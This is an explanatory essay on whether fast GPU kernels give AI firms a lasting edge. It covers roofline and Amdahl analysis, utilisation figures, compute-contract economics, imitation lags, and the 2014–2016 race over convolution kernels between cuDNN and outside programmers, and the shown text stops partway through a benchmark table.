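# Do fast GPU kernels and other software optimisations give a lasting competitive advantage in AI?

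## What GPU kernels are and how they are made faster

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images for video games. AI developers now use them, along with similar chips, to train and run nearly all large AI models. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) or setting every negative number in a table to zero. It is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. A language model is a long chain of these operations, so the GPU runs many kernels in turn for each word of output.

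Two kernels can produce the same result on the same chip, with one running several hundred times faster than the other. AI companies buy many expensive chips, so they also pay specialists to write faster kernels. Whether this work gives a company an advantage over its rivals, and for how long, depends partly on what makes a kernel slow and who can fix it.

### Memory, arithmetic and the roofline

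A GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, its many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), draw on one large main memory. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B200 chip has 148 SMs and 192 GB of main memory. Each SM also has its own small, much faster memory, called "shared memory" because the threads running on that SM share it. *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell* (Dakkak, Liu and Wang, 2025) gives its size as 228 KB per SM. The chip's shared memory therefore totals about 34 MB, less than a five-thousandth of its main memory.

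A model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, often take up many gigabytes. They are stored in main memory, and an SM must load them before it can use them. If a kernel loads the same number repeatedly, or does very little arithmetic with each number it loads, the arithmetic circuits are left idle.

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, put this into a formula that engineers still use:

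attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that main memory can deliver each second. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a kernel does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. On a graph, the formula looks like a roof that slopes up to a flat top. A kernel on the slope is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up. A kernel on the flat part is compute-bound. The two parts meet at the ridge point, where operations per byte equal the peak arithmetic speed divided by the bandwidth. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors with the same memory bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the arithmetic speed, which moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A program that did less than one operation per byte gained nothing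 from the extra arithmetic speed.

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU is a current example. Systems built around it brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). NVIDIA lists a peak of 4,000 trillion operations per second (4,000 TFLOPS) on 16-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. The GPU's ridge point is 4,000 divided by 19.2, or about 208 operations per byte. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, a kernel has to do more than 400 operations for every number it moves.

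One of the cases in NVIDIA's guide is a neural network layer that turns 1,024 inputs into 4,096 outputs. With a batch of 512 examples, the layer does 315 operations per byte. Bandwidth would allow 19.2 × 315 = 6,048 TFLOPS, which is more than the chip's peak, so the work is compute-bound and takes at least 1.07 microseconds. With a batch of one, the layer does about 1 operation per byte, so bandwidth allows only about 19.2 TFLOPS, about half of one per cent of the peak, and the work takes at least 0.44 microseconds. The larger batch involves 512 times as much work, but its minimum time is about two and a half times as long, because the chip fetches the weights only once in either case.

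These are best-case figures. NVIDIA's guide lists latency as another limit, because a job too small to occupy the whole chip spends much of its time on fixed delays, and a layer this small might well have that problem. Utilisation is a common measure of the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. In this example, even a perfect kernel would reach only half a per cent at batch size one, so low utilisation does not by itself mean that a kernel is badly written.

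Language models work in two stages that fall on different parts of the roofline. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) go through each layer together, so a long prompt acts like a large batch and the work is usually compute-bound. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for each token. Vultr, a cloud provider, describes this stage as primarily memory-bound. Operators therefore decode for many users at once, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of online notes, explains a simple model of this by the chip designer Reiner Pope, in which the server starts a new batch about every 20 milliseconds. That is roughly the time a Rubin GPU needs to read its whole memory once (about 15 milliseconds), plus some margin. The gain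 from batching is limited because the chip must still fetch a separate record of each user's conversation.

### How programmers make kernels faster

Tiling is the basic method for matrix multiplication. Each entry in the result depends on a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of the other, so the simplest kernel fetches the same rows and columns from main memory repeatedly. A tiled kernel copies a small block of each matrix into shared memory, does all the arithmetic those blocks allow, and then moves on to the next pair. AMD's *A Block GEMM on MI300* calculates that square tiles T numbers wide cut fetches from main memory by a factor of T.

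Dakkak and colleagues at the software company Modular began with a four-line kernel on a B200 that ran at 0.3% of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix kernels. They raised this to 8.7% by using tiles 64 numbers wide and tensor cores, the chip's special circuits for matrix arithmetic. They then rearranged the data inside shared memory so that threads no longer had to wait for the same part of it, which nearly doubled the speed to 16.4%.

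Fusion means doing several operations in one kernel. Suppose the layer in the Rubin example is followed by two steps, one that adds a constant to each output and one that sets negative outputs to zero. If each step runs as a separate kernel, it reads the whole table of outputs from main memory and writes it back. At batch size 512, that takes 0.44 microseconds per step, or 0.87 for both, on top of 1.07 for the matrix multiplication. Yet the two steps add only about a thousandth to the arithmetic. A fused kernel applies both steps while the outputs are still on the chip, which saves nearly all of the 0.87 microseconds. FlashAttention, a family of kernels, gets much of its speed from fusion.

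Lower-precision numbers help on both sides of the roofline, since they take up fewer bytes and the chip can process more of them per second. Rubin's peak on 8-bit numbers is 17,500 TFLOPS, more than four times its 16-bit peak, but halving the size of every number only doubles the operations per byte. The layer from the example, at batch size 512, would therefore go from compute-bound to memory-bound and run about three times faster. NVIDIA reports a similar pattern for cuBLAS, which ran large multiplications 4.6 times faster with 4-bit numbers on a Blackwell system than with 8-bit numbers on the older H200. Some of that speedup came from the newer chip, and the gains were smaller on a mixed set of smaller matrices, where bandwidth mattered more. Fewer bits make the numbers coarser, so developers have to check that the model's answers do not get worse.

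The roofline formula assumes that a kernel fetches data and does arithmetic at the same time, but programmers have to arrange this. In the 16-bit example, fetching and writing take 0.71 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.07, so doing one after the other would take 1.78. To overlap them, programmers have the kernel fetch the next tile while it multiplies the current one (software pipelining), and they often assign some groups of threads to fetching and others to multiplying (warp specialisation) (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, *GPU-Tile-Sim*, 2026). In a later part of *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell*, Taha, Liu and colleagues at Modular (2025) used pipelining and paired SMs to get the same kernel to 85% of the best known speed. A week later, Taha and colleagues beat that best with 1,772 TFLOPS. The B200's peak for this kind of work is 2,250 TFLOPS, according to Modal's *What is arithmetic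 intensity?*, so the record kernel had a utilisation of 79%.

All of Modular's figures are for one problem size, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Speed depends heavily on size. If each SM handles one tile at a time, a job of 148 tiles fills a B200 exactly, while a job of 149 needs a second round in which 147 SMs sit idle. *Why are CUDA kernels hard to optimize?* gives results from eight GPU models by three makers, showing that a library could run close to peak speed at some matrix sizes and at half of peak or less at sizes right next to them. Programmers can therefore gain a lot by tuning a kernel for the exact shapes that one model uses, particularly if the vendor's engineers have done little work on those shapes. This variation is also a reason to be wary of any speed-up measured at a single size.

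Much of this work does not stay useful for long. Blackwell chips added a new on-chip memory for the tensor cores, and Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran note that the older data-movement instructions cannot reach it. To use the new chips fully, programmers had to restructure kernels they had tuned for the previous generation.

### Who writes the software

Most people who build AI models never write a kernel. They describe the model in a framework, and other software turns the description into instructions for the chip.

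| Layer | Examples | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | Open-source teams, many of them at Meta and Google |
| Compiler | XLA, torch.compile | Compiler engineers at large technology firms and in open-source projects |
| Vendor library | cuBLAS, cuDNN | The chip maker's own engineers |
| Hand-written kernel | FlashAttention, Modular's matrix kernel | Specialists at AI labs, universities and software companies |
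| Chip instructions | PTX, SASS | Compilers, and occasionally an expert by hand |

Not every operation passes through every layer. For an ordinary matrix multiplication, PyTorch can call cuBLAS. For a less common series of operations, a compiler can fuse the steps and generate a new kernel. If neither the library nor the compiler provides a fast enough kernel, a specialist writes one by hand, usually in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, or in Triton, a higher-level language in which the programmer works with blocks of data and the compiler manages the individual threads. On NVIDIA chips, the code then becomes PTX, a low-level language that resembles assembly, and finally SASS, the chip's own instructions. A few programmers write PTX directly to use features that the higher layers don't expose.

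Few people can do this well. In *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, a newsletter article from June 2026, maderix guesses that a few hundred people can write kernels of FlashAttention's standard. That scarcity would seem to favour the companies that employ them, but expertise also spreads in public. In *Outperforming cuBLAS on NVFP4*, cudaforfun lists several programmers outside NVIDIA who have matched or beaten cuBLAS on Blackwell for particular kinds of matrix multiplication and explained how they did it. One of them, gau-nernst, reached 98% of cuBLAS's speed at one matrix size while learning the chip's new instructions, and published the code. Modular also published its kernels.

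A speed-up measures how much faster a new kernel runs than an old one on the same chip. It can be worth a lot of money to whoever runs the kernel, but it gives a competitive advantage only if rivals don't have an equally fast one. If a company doubles the speed of its software and its best rival makes no improvement, the company has a twofold lead. If the rival has an equivalent kernel a month later, both can do more with the same chips and neither is ahead. Judging the effect on competition therefore requires knowing how large such leads have been and how long rivals have taken to catch up.

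## What a faster kernel is worth to the firm that has it

A kernel accounts for only part of the time a model takes to train or to answer. If a firm doubles the speed of a kernel that takes a tenth of that time, the whole job runs about 5% faster. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the general rule:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the kernel's share of the running time, s is the kernel's speed-up and S is the speed-up of the whole job. Even an infinitely fast kernel removes only its own share of the time, so S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

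Google's AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models write programs and automated tests pick out the best ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's main family of models. This made the kernel for that multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so it must have taken about 5% of the training time for the total to fall by 1%. Google gives the 1% as a round number, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide by improving the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, a change that involved no kernel.

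Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on how the company trained a large language model, describes a more extreme case. The engineers replaced a kernel that used only 10% of the available memory bandwidth with one that used about 80%. If both moved the same amount of data, the new kernel was eight times as fast, but each training step sped up by only 1.03× because the old kernel had taken only about 3% of the time. Gains this small are still worth having because they multiply. Together with three other changes, which gave 1.10×, 1.06× and 1.03×, the new kernel made training more than a fifth faster.

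### How much of a workload better kernels can reach

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured p for whole classes of kernels. They timed each kernel in seven workloads on NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020, and sorted the kernels by name. The "already optimal" class held FlashAttention, matrix multiplications from cuBLAS, and convolutions from cuDNN (NVIDIA's library for neural networks). The "addressable" class held simpler operations, such as normalising a row of numbers or looking up entries in a large table. Copying and rearranging data took most of the remaining time.

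| Workload | "Already optimal" | Addressable | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B language model, answering | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| Qwen 14B language model, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| Qwen 14B language model, answering | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| DLRM recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.21% |
| ResNet-50 image classifier, running | 36.8% | 46.1% | not given |
| ResNet-50 image classifier, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | not given |
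| DLRM recommender, running | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% |

A recommender ranks items, such as videos or adverts, for each user. To project the saving for this recommender, Agarwal and colleagues tested AI-written kernels on 12 operations that recommenders use. Five of the 12 beat the fastest existing version, with a median speed-up of 1.552×. A speed-up of that size cuts a kernel's running time by 35.6%, so the projected saving is 58.2% × 5/12 × 35.6%, or about 8.6%. The largest speed-up, 6.9×, came from a kernel that fused eight table lookups and joined the results. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, have no similar series of lookups to fuse.

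Agarwal and colleagues estimate a realistic gain of roughly 1% for transformers. The higher figures in the table, 1.3% to 2.5%, apply only if the recommender's win rate and speed-up also hold for transformers. With the lower values from a general set of test problems (a 37% win rate and a median speed-up of 1.235×), the projected savings are 0.6% to 1.2%.

The 1% that Agarwal and colleagues call a bound is an estimate of what present AI-written kernels would achieve. Cutting the time of every addressable kernel to zero would reduce the language models' total time by 9% to 17%. The estimate also assumes that nobody can improve on cuBLAS or FlashAttention, because it gives the "already optimal" class a gain of zero. These kernels take up most of the total time, so making them 5% faster on the 70B model would save about 4% of the total, three times the projected saving from the addressable class.

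Some evidence goes against the assumption. Programmers outside NVIDIA have beaten cuBLAS at particular matrix sizes on Blackwell chips, and AlphaEvolve sped up one version of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. Agarwal and colleagues themselves verified three AI-written convolution kernels that were faster than the existing ones, even though they class convolutions as "already optimal". The assumption is probably safest for an old chip like the A100, because NVIDIA's engineers have had six years to tune kernels for it.

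Some kernels have no room left for improvement. In the training workload for the 14B model, updating the weights took 18% of the time. This step has to move 88 GB of data, which takes about 59 milliseconds at the A100's practical bandwidth, and the existing kernel already did it in 56.

### How much speed is left

Utilisation also limits the possible speedup. If a program runs at a share u of the chip's peak speed, no kernel for the same computation can make it more than 1/u times faster. A program at 40% of peak can become at most 2.5 times faster, and one at 85% at most 1.18 times. The record matrix kernel on the B200 runs at 79% of peak, so it can become at most 1.27 times faster.

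Large training runs are usually well below these levels. Microsoft AI sustained about 20% on 8,192 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running on the newer B300, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives an average of 21% and a peak of 31% for a run on up to 512 GPUs. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training jobs on a group of NVIDIA's own large clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, when 35% to 50% would be healthy. The same paper shows that the figures firms get from their software can be far too high. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% but counters on the chips showed 26%, because the software had overcounted the model's arithmetic.

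At 20% utilisation, the 1/u formula allows at most a fivefold gain, but faster kernels alone could not achieve it. GPUs in a large run spend much of their time exchanging data or waiting for one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the loss from communication at 10% to 15% on 64 GPUs. Idle time adds another 15% to 25% when engineers split a model's layers into four stages on different GPUs. Microsoft AI also deliberately gave up some speed so that two identical runs would produce exactly the same model. A single operation can get much closer to full utilisation than a whole run. *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP* (2026) describes a method that raised utilisation from 29% to 75% for the forward pass of attention on 128 GPUs.

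The formula greatly overstates the possible gain for memory-bound work. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured a recommender that trained at 1.43% utilisation, which would imply a possible 70-fold gain, but memory bandwidth would cap it at far less.

The formula also applies only while the computation stays the same. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that with 4-bit numbers, utilisation measured against a chip's 16-bit peak can exceed 100%. Microsoft AI's 20% is also measured against the 16-bit peak, but parts of the run used 8-bit numbers, so the chips were further from their limit than the figure suggests. Changing the model can matter even more. Over four versions of Microsoft's model, utilisation fell from 22% to 20%, yet the first version's design would have needed 1.69 times the compute to match the quality of the last. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the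 AI company Magic reports that its training recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight models, which is a larger gain than any kernel could give a program already running at 20% utilisation.

A firm can also lose its lead without any rival copying its kernels, because new model designs can undo earlier kernel work. When Microsoft AI moved to a design with more, smaller components, utilisation fell from 22% to 16%, and the engineers had to find new optimisations to bring it back up to 20%. In the opinion piece *The Half-Life of the AI Stack*, Rickard argues that speed is hard to turn into a long-term advantage partly because new models, techniques and hardware quickly make optimisations obsolete.

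### From speed to money

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), which took the figure from a SpaceX securities filing. If better software raised throughput, the work the chips do per second, by 10%, Anthropic could do the same work with 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the capacity. The capacity saved would be worth about $114 million a month, or about $0.7 billion over a six-month lead on rivals.

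The contract has since grown. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. At that rate, a 10% gain would be worth about $280 million a month, or $1.7 billion over six months.

It is hard to get a 10% gain across a whole workload from one kernel. A kernel that takes half the running time would have to become 22% faster, and one that takes 5% could not produce that gain even if its time fell to zero. A 1% saving like Google's would be worth $12.5 million a month on the original contract. But when utilisation is low, each percentage point gained is worth more than it may look. Going from 20% to 21% means 5% more throughput, which would be worth about $60 million a month.

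These sums value computing at what it costs. A firm with more customers than it can serve might gain more by using the extra throughput to serve them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar of computing. At that ratio, 10% more throughput on the original contract would bring in about $260 million a month. This rough figure is probably too high, since some of the computing goes to training and research, and new customers might pay less than existing ones.

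Once rivals caught up, Anthropic would still save its $114 million a month, but they could use their own lower costs to cut prices.

### The lead of a firm that keeps improving

A firm can stay ahead even if rivals eventually copy everything it does. Suppose the speed of its software multiplies by g each year, and rivals get each improvement L years later. After t years the firm's software is g^t times as fast as at the start, while the rivals' is g^(t − L) times as fast. Dividing one by the other gives a constant lead:

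lead = g^L

| Yearly improvement (g) | One-month lag | Three-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.03× | 1.11× | 1.5× |
| 2× | 1.06× | 1.19× | 2× |
| 3× | 1.10× | 1.32× | 3× |

A firm with a 1.32× lead could do with $1.25 billion of computing what would cost its rivals $1.65 billion. If rivals were only one month behind, the same rate of improvement would give a lead of just 1.10×, so the size of the lead also depends on how long rivals take to catch up.

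Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* gives some indication of how large g might be. On the GB300 chip, the speed of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software, in training the large model DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,088 TFLOPS per GPU in November 2025 to 1,648 in June 2026. That is a factor of 1.5 in seven months, or about 2 in a year at that rate. The figures cover one model on one new chip, and software usually has the most room for improvement when a chip is new.

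Megatron Core is also open source, so any AI company can use its improvements, and none gains a lead from them. For the formula to measure a competitive lead, g has to count only the improvements that a firm keeps private. Even those can lose their value when public software gets better. Microsoft AI wrote its own attention kernel because FlashAttention-4 was not yet available, and later switched to FlashAttention-4, which was 1.14 times as fast.

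On one chip, g also cannot stay high indefinitely. A program that starts at 20% utilisation would reach the chip's peak in 2.3 years if its speed doubled every year, or in about 18 months if it tripled. To keep up the pace, the firm would need new chips, lower precision or a different model. Each of these changes forces the firm to redo some of its earlier work, which gives rivals a chance to catch up.

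### What economists found about imitation

Economists have long studied the lag L in other industries. Edwin Mansfield, in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), collected data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. They would still have needed time to get a new process running themselves, so the full lag may well have been longer.

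*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* gives much longer times, 4.8 years for technology to spread from firm to firm and 3.3 years for science. These figures measure the most common delay before others cited the work, and rivals may have heard of it much earlier. If AI firms kept their software to themselves for one year, Mansfield's figure for factory processes, the formula would give a threefold lead at g = 3. But there is no strong reason to expect kernels to leak as slowly as factory processes did in the 1980s.

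Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research executives in 130 lines of manufacturing business about how well different methods protect an innovation from imitators. The executives rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Method | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
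| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents to prevent duplication | 3.52 | 4.33 |

An AI lab that runs a kernel in its own data centres is using it as a process, which is easier to keep secret because customers see only the model's answers. A company that sells fast software is selling a product, and its customers can at least measure the speed and may be able to inspect the code. Going by the executives' ratings, such a company would do better to rely on sales and service than on secrecy.

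The survey is weaker evidence on how long an advantage lasts. The high score for lead time means executives thought it valuable to be first, but it doesn't show how many months a lead lasts. The survey also covered manufacturers rather than software firms and left out companies without publicly traded securities, including most start-ups.

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, argued that when an innovation is easy to imitate, the profits often go to the owners of complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to bring it to market, such as factories, distribution and customer service. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, his revised version of the argument, uses the example of EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its market leadership within six years and had left the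 business by the eighth year.

Teece contrasts technology that is easy to protect, such as the formula for Coca-Cola, with technology that is almost impossible to protect, such as the Simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best solution to certain planning problems. A published kernel is like the Simplex algorithm, since anyone with the right chip can use it. A secret kernel is closer to the Coca-Cola formula, but a rival doesn't need its code if the rival's own engineers can write something equally fast.

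A kernel's complementary assets are chips, data centres, models and customers. A large AI lab already has models and customers, and can run a new kernel on billions of dollars' worth of computing. A small company that has only the kernel must find someone to pay for it.

Chip owners may also take a share of the gain. If every lab gets 10% more from the same GPU, each can afford to pay more for it, and in a shortage the owner can raise the price. SpaceX, which supplies Anthropic with computing capacity, is well placed to do this. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX told US regulators that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", and either company can give 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic alone had the faster software, other customers would have no reason to offer SpaceX more, and Anthropic could keep most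 of the gain.

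## The contest over convolution kernels, 2014 to 2016

The first well-documented race over deep learning kernels was about convolution, the main operation in networks that recognise images. In a convolution, a GPU slides a small grid of weights (a filter) across an image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. In *cltorch*, Perkins (2016) timed an image-recognition network layer by layer and found that convolutions took the vast majority of the time, so a faster convolution kernel sped up nearly all of the network's computation.

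Alex Krizhevsky wrote the early standard, cuda-convnet, and used his GPU code to train AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. His second version, cuda-convnet2, came out in 2014. It was very fast in the cases he had tuned it for, but much less so in others. According to *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014), it did badly with batches of 64 images or fewer. Krizhevsky had tuned the original code for the GTX 580, and it did not carry over well to newer chips. On the later K20, a more general method ran 1.3 times as fast.

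### NVIDIA's library and its first rivals

NVIDIA released its cuDNN library in September 2014. Until then, every research group had to write its own kernels and rewrite them for each new generation of chips. Chetlur and colleagues wanted one library that would work reasonably well for every layer shape, need no extra memory and be easy to move to future chips. Their kernel turns a convolution into a matrix multiplication, which usually requires copying each part of the image several times into a large table in main memory. Their kernel instead builds the table one tile at a time in on-chip memory, so it never stores the whole table.

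On a K40, cuDNN ran at between 0.8 and 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, and did best at small batch sizes. It also made a standard network train 1.36 times as fast in Caffe, a popular framework. But on the newer GTX 980 it reached only 30% to 51% of peak speed, so even on its best layer another kernel could have run almost twice as fast.

InfoQ's *Nvidia Introduces cuDNN, a CUDA-based library for Deep Neural Networks* (2014) quotes Eugenio Culurciello, founder of the start-up TeraDeep, pointing out that cuda-convnet2 was faster than cuDNN. Jonathan Tompson, a doctoral student at New York University, found that cuDNN slowed down his network.

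Culurciello also mentioned a different method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT). It converts the image and the filter into frequencies, so that convolution becomes a multiplication at each frequency. A large filter then takes hardly more computation than a small one. But the program has to pad every filter to the size of the image, which takes a lot of memory and wastes computation when the filters are small. Chetlur and colleagues had considered the FFT for cuDNN and decided against it, partly for this reason.

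Two months after the cuDNN paper, a team at Facebook showed that NVIDIA could have made some convolutions much faster by using FFTs. *Fast Convolutional Nets with fbfft* (Vasilache, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) compared FFT convolutions with cuDNN 1.0 on 8,232 combinations of layer sizes. The largest speed-up was 23.5×, for an artificial layer with 13 × 13 filters. With 3 × 3 filters, the FFT was usually slower, and its best speed-up was 1.84×.

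The gain on AlexNet was more modest. Facebook's FFT version took 284 milliseconds, compared with 469 for NVIDIA's cuDNN and 307 for cuda-convnet2, which Krizhevsky had already given away. Facebook's code was thus 1.65 times as fast as cuDNN but only 8% faster than cuda-convnet2. Vasilache and colleagues had used NVIDIA's own FFT library for these tests. They then wrote a replacement, fbfft, that was more than 1.5 times as fast at the sizes they cared about, and published the code.

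### Why outsiders could beat the chip maker

NVIDIA knew its chips better than anyone else, but as Vasilache and colleagues note, a vendor has to perform well across many applications. An outsider could concentrate on one chip and the few layer shapes that appeared in well-known networks.

Tools were a second obstacle, and NVIDIA's were better at first. When a programmer writes in CUDA, NVIDIA's compiler orders the instructions and decides which registers (the small stores next to the arithmetic circuits) hold which numbers. *maxDNN* (Lavin, 2015) mentions anecdotal evidence that nobody could get past about 80% of a chip's peak speed with CUDA code. NVIDIA's engineers had reached 91% with the cuBLAS matrix kernel on Maxwell, the chip generation of the GTX 980, by optimising the assembly code. The CUDA toolkit gave outsiders no way to do the same.

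Scott Gray of Nervana Systems, an AI start-up, wrote his own assembler, maxas, which gave him full control over instructions and registers. His matrix kernel used software pipelining, and 98.8% of the instructions in its inner loop did arithmetic. The kernel reached 96% of the GPU's peak performance.

A kernel at 96% of peak is only about 5% faster than one at 91%. The technique increased speed far more in convolution, where cuDNN was much further from peak. Gray had published maxas together with the matrix kernel, and Lavin, who worked at eBay, adapted that kernel for convolution, mostly by changing how it calculated memory addresses. In January 2015 he tested the result, maxDNN, on a GTX 980 against a pre-release of cuDNN 2. On AlexNet's five convolution layers, maxDNN ran at 93% to 96% of peak and cuDNN at 33% to 58%, so maxDNN was 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast.

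It was also much narrower. It handled only the forward pass, in which the network produces an answer, not the backward pass that training also needs. It worked best when the batch size and the number of filters were multiples of 64, and its efficiency dropped to 70% on one layer with 96 filters.

Nervana released kernels for both passes at about the same time. Nervana's *Preview release of convolutional kernels* gives a total of 701 ms for five test layers, against 1,512 ms for cuDNN 2. The apparent lead of 2.2× is not reliable, because Nervana ran its kernels on a Maxwell chip and took NVIDIA's figures from a GK110, a chip from the previous generation. The precision also differed, since Nervana stored its numbers in 16 bits, although the chip still did the arithmetic in 32 bits.

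### Winograd's method

Gray and Lavin next worked together on reducing the arithmetic in convolution. In September 2015, *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lavin and Gray, 2015) adapted a method that the mathematician Shmuel Winograd had published by 1980. The method suits small filters, and by 2015 the best image networks mostly used 3 × 3 filters, for which the FFT was a poor fit.

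The smallest useful case is F(2,3), which computes two outputs of a three-number filter in one dimension. The inputs are d₀, d₁, d₂ and d₃, and the filter is g₀, g₁, g₂. The ordinary calculation takes six multiplications:

y₀ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂

y₁ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂

Winograd's version first computes four products:

m₁ = (d₀ − d₂) × g₀

m₂ = (d₁ + d₂) × (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2

m₃ = (d₂ − d₁) × (g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

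m₄ = (d₁ − d₃) × g₂

The outputs are then y₀ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and y₁ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄. The first formula works because m₂ + m₃ expands to d₁g₁ + d₂g₀ + d₂g₂. Adding m₁, which is d₀g₀ − d₂g₀, cancels the d₂g₀ term and leaves y₀.

For example, with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and filter 1, 2, 3, the ordinary calculation gives 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and 2 + 6 + 12 = 20. Winograd's four products are −2, 15, 1 and −6, which combine to give the same outputs, −2 + 15 + 1 = 14 and 15 − 1 + 6 = 20.

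The method replaces two multiplications with a larger number of additions. This helps on a GPU only because the kernel does not have to repeat the additions every time. The filter sums, such as (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2, are the same at every position in the image, and the kernel can reuse the input sums for every filter in the layer. It can also add up the products from all the input channels before combining them into outputs. By Lavin and Gray's formulas, the input and output steps add about 1.4% to the arithmetic for a layer with 256 channels and 256 filters.

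The saving is larger in two dimensions. A 2 × 2 block of outputs from a 3 × 3 filter takes 4 × 4 = 16 multiplications instead of 36, a reduction of 2.25×. A 4 × 4 block takes 36 instead of 144, a reduction of 4×, but larger blocks need more additions and lose numerical accuracy.

Lavin and Gray tested the 2 × 2 version on a Titan X, a larger Maxwell GPU, using VGG, a network with only 3 × 3 filters. At a batch size of 16, it did the equivalent of 9.49 TFLOPS of ordinary convolution, although the chip's peak was 6.96 TFLOPS. Even a perfectly tuned kernel could not have matched that speed if it performed all the ordinary multiplications.

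With 32-bit numbers, the new kernel was 2.26 times as fast as cuDNN 3 at a batch size of 1 and 1.48 times as fast at 64. The largest speed-up, 7.28× at a batch size of 8, is weak evidence of how much Winograd's method helps, because cuDNN had selected its FFT kernel at that size when another would have been much faster. Lavin and Gray thought this was probably a bug.

### How quickly NVIDIA caught up

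In July 2014, Soumith Chintala, a Facebook researcher and co-author of the fbfft paper, set up *convnet-benchmarks* (2014), a public comparison of convolution code. It gives the time for one forward and one backward pass through well-known networks, averaged over ten runs. He updated the page as new software came out, and surviving copies show three stages of the contest. All three use a Titan X, so differences between chips no longer affect the comparison.

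The earliest copy, *convnet benchmarks*, lists cuDNN 2 and probably dates from the spring or summer of 2015. AMD's copy, *convnet-benchmarks*, includes cuDNN 3 but not TensorFlow, which Google released in November 2015, so it most likely dates from between July and November 2015. The last version includes cuDNN 4, which developers were using by mid-December 2015. Perkins used its figures in June 2016.

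The table below gives cuDNN's time divided by Nervana's, with both at 32-bit precision. Nervana was faster where the figure is above 1.

| Network | cuDNN 2 (mid-2015) | cuDNN 3 (late 2015) | cuDNN 4 (early 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.12 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Overfeat | 1.98 | 0.82 | 1.27 |
| VGG | 1.75 | 1.04 | 1.65 |
| GoogLeNet | not given | 1.34 | 1.74 |

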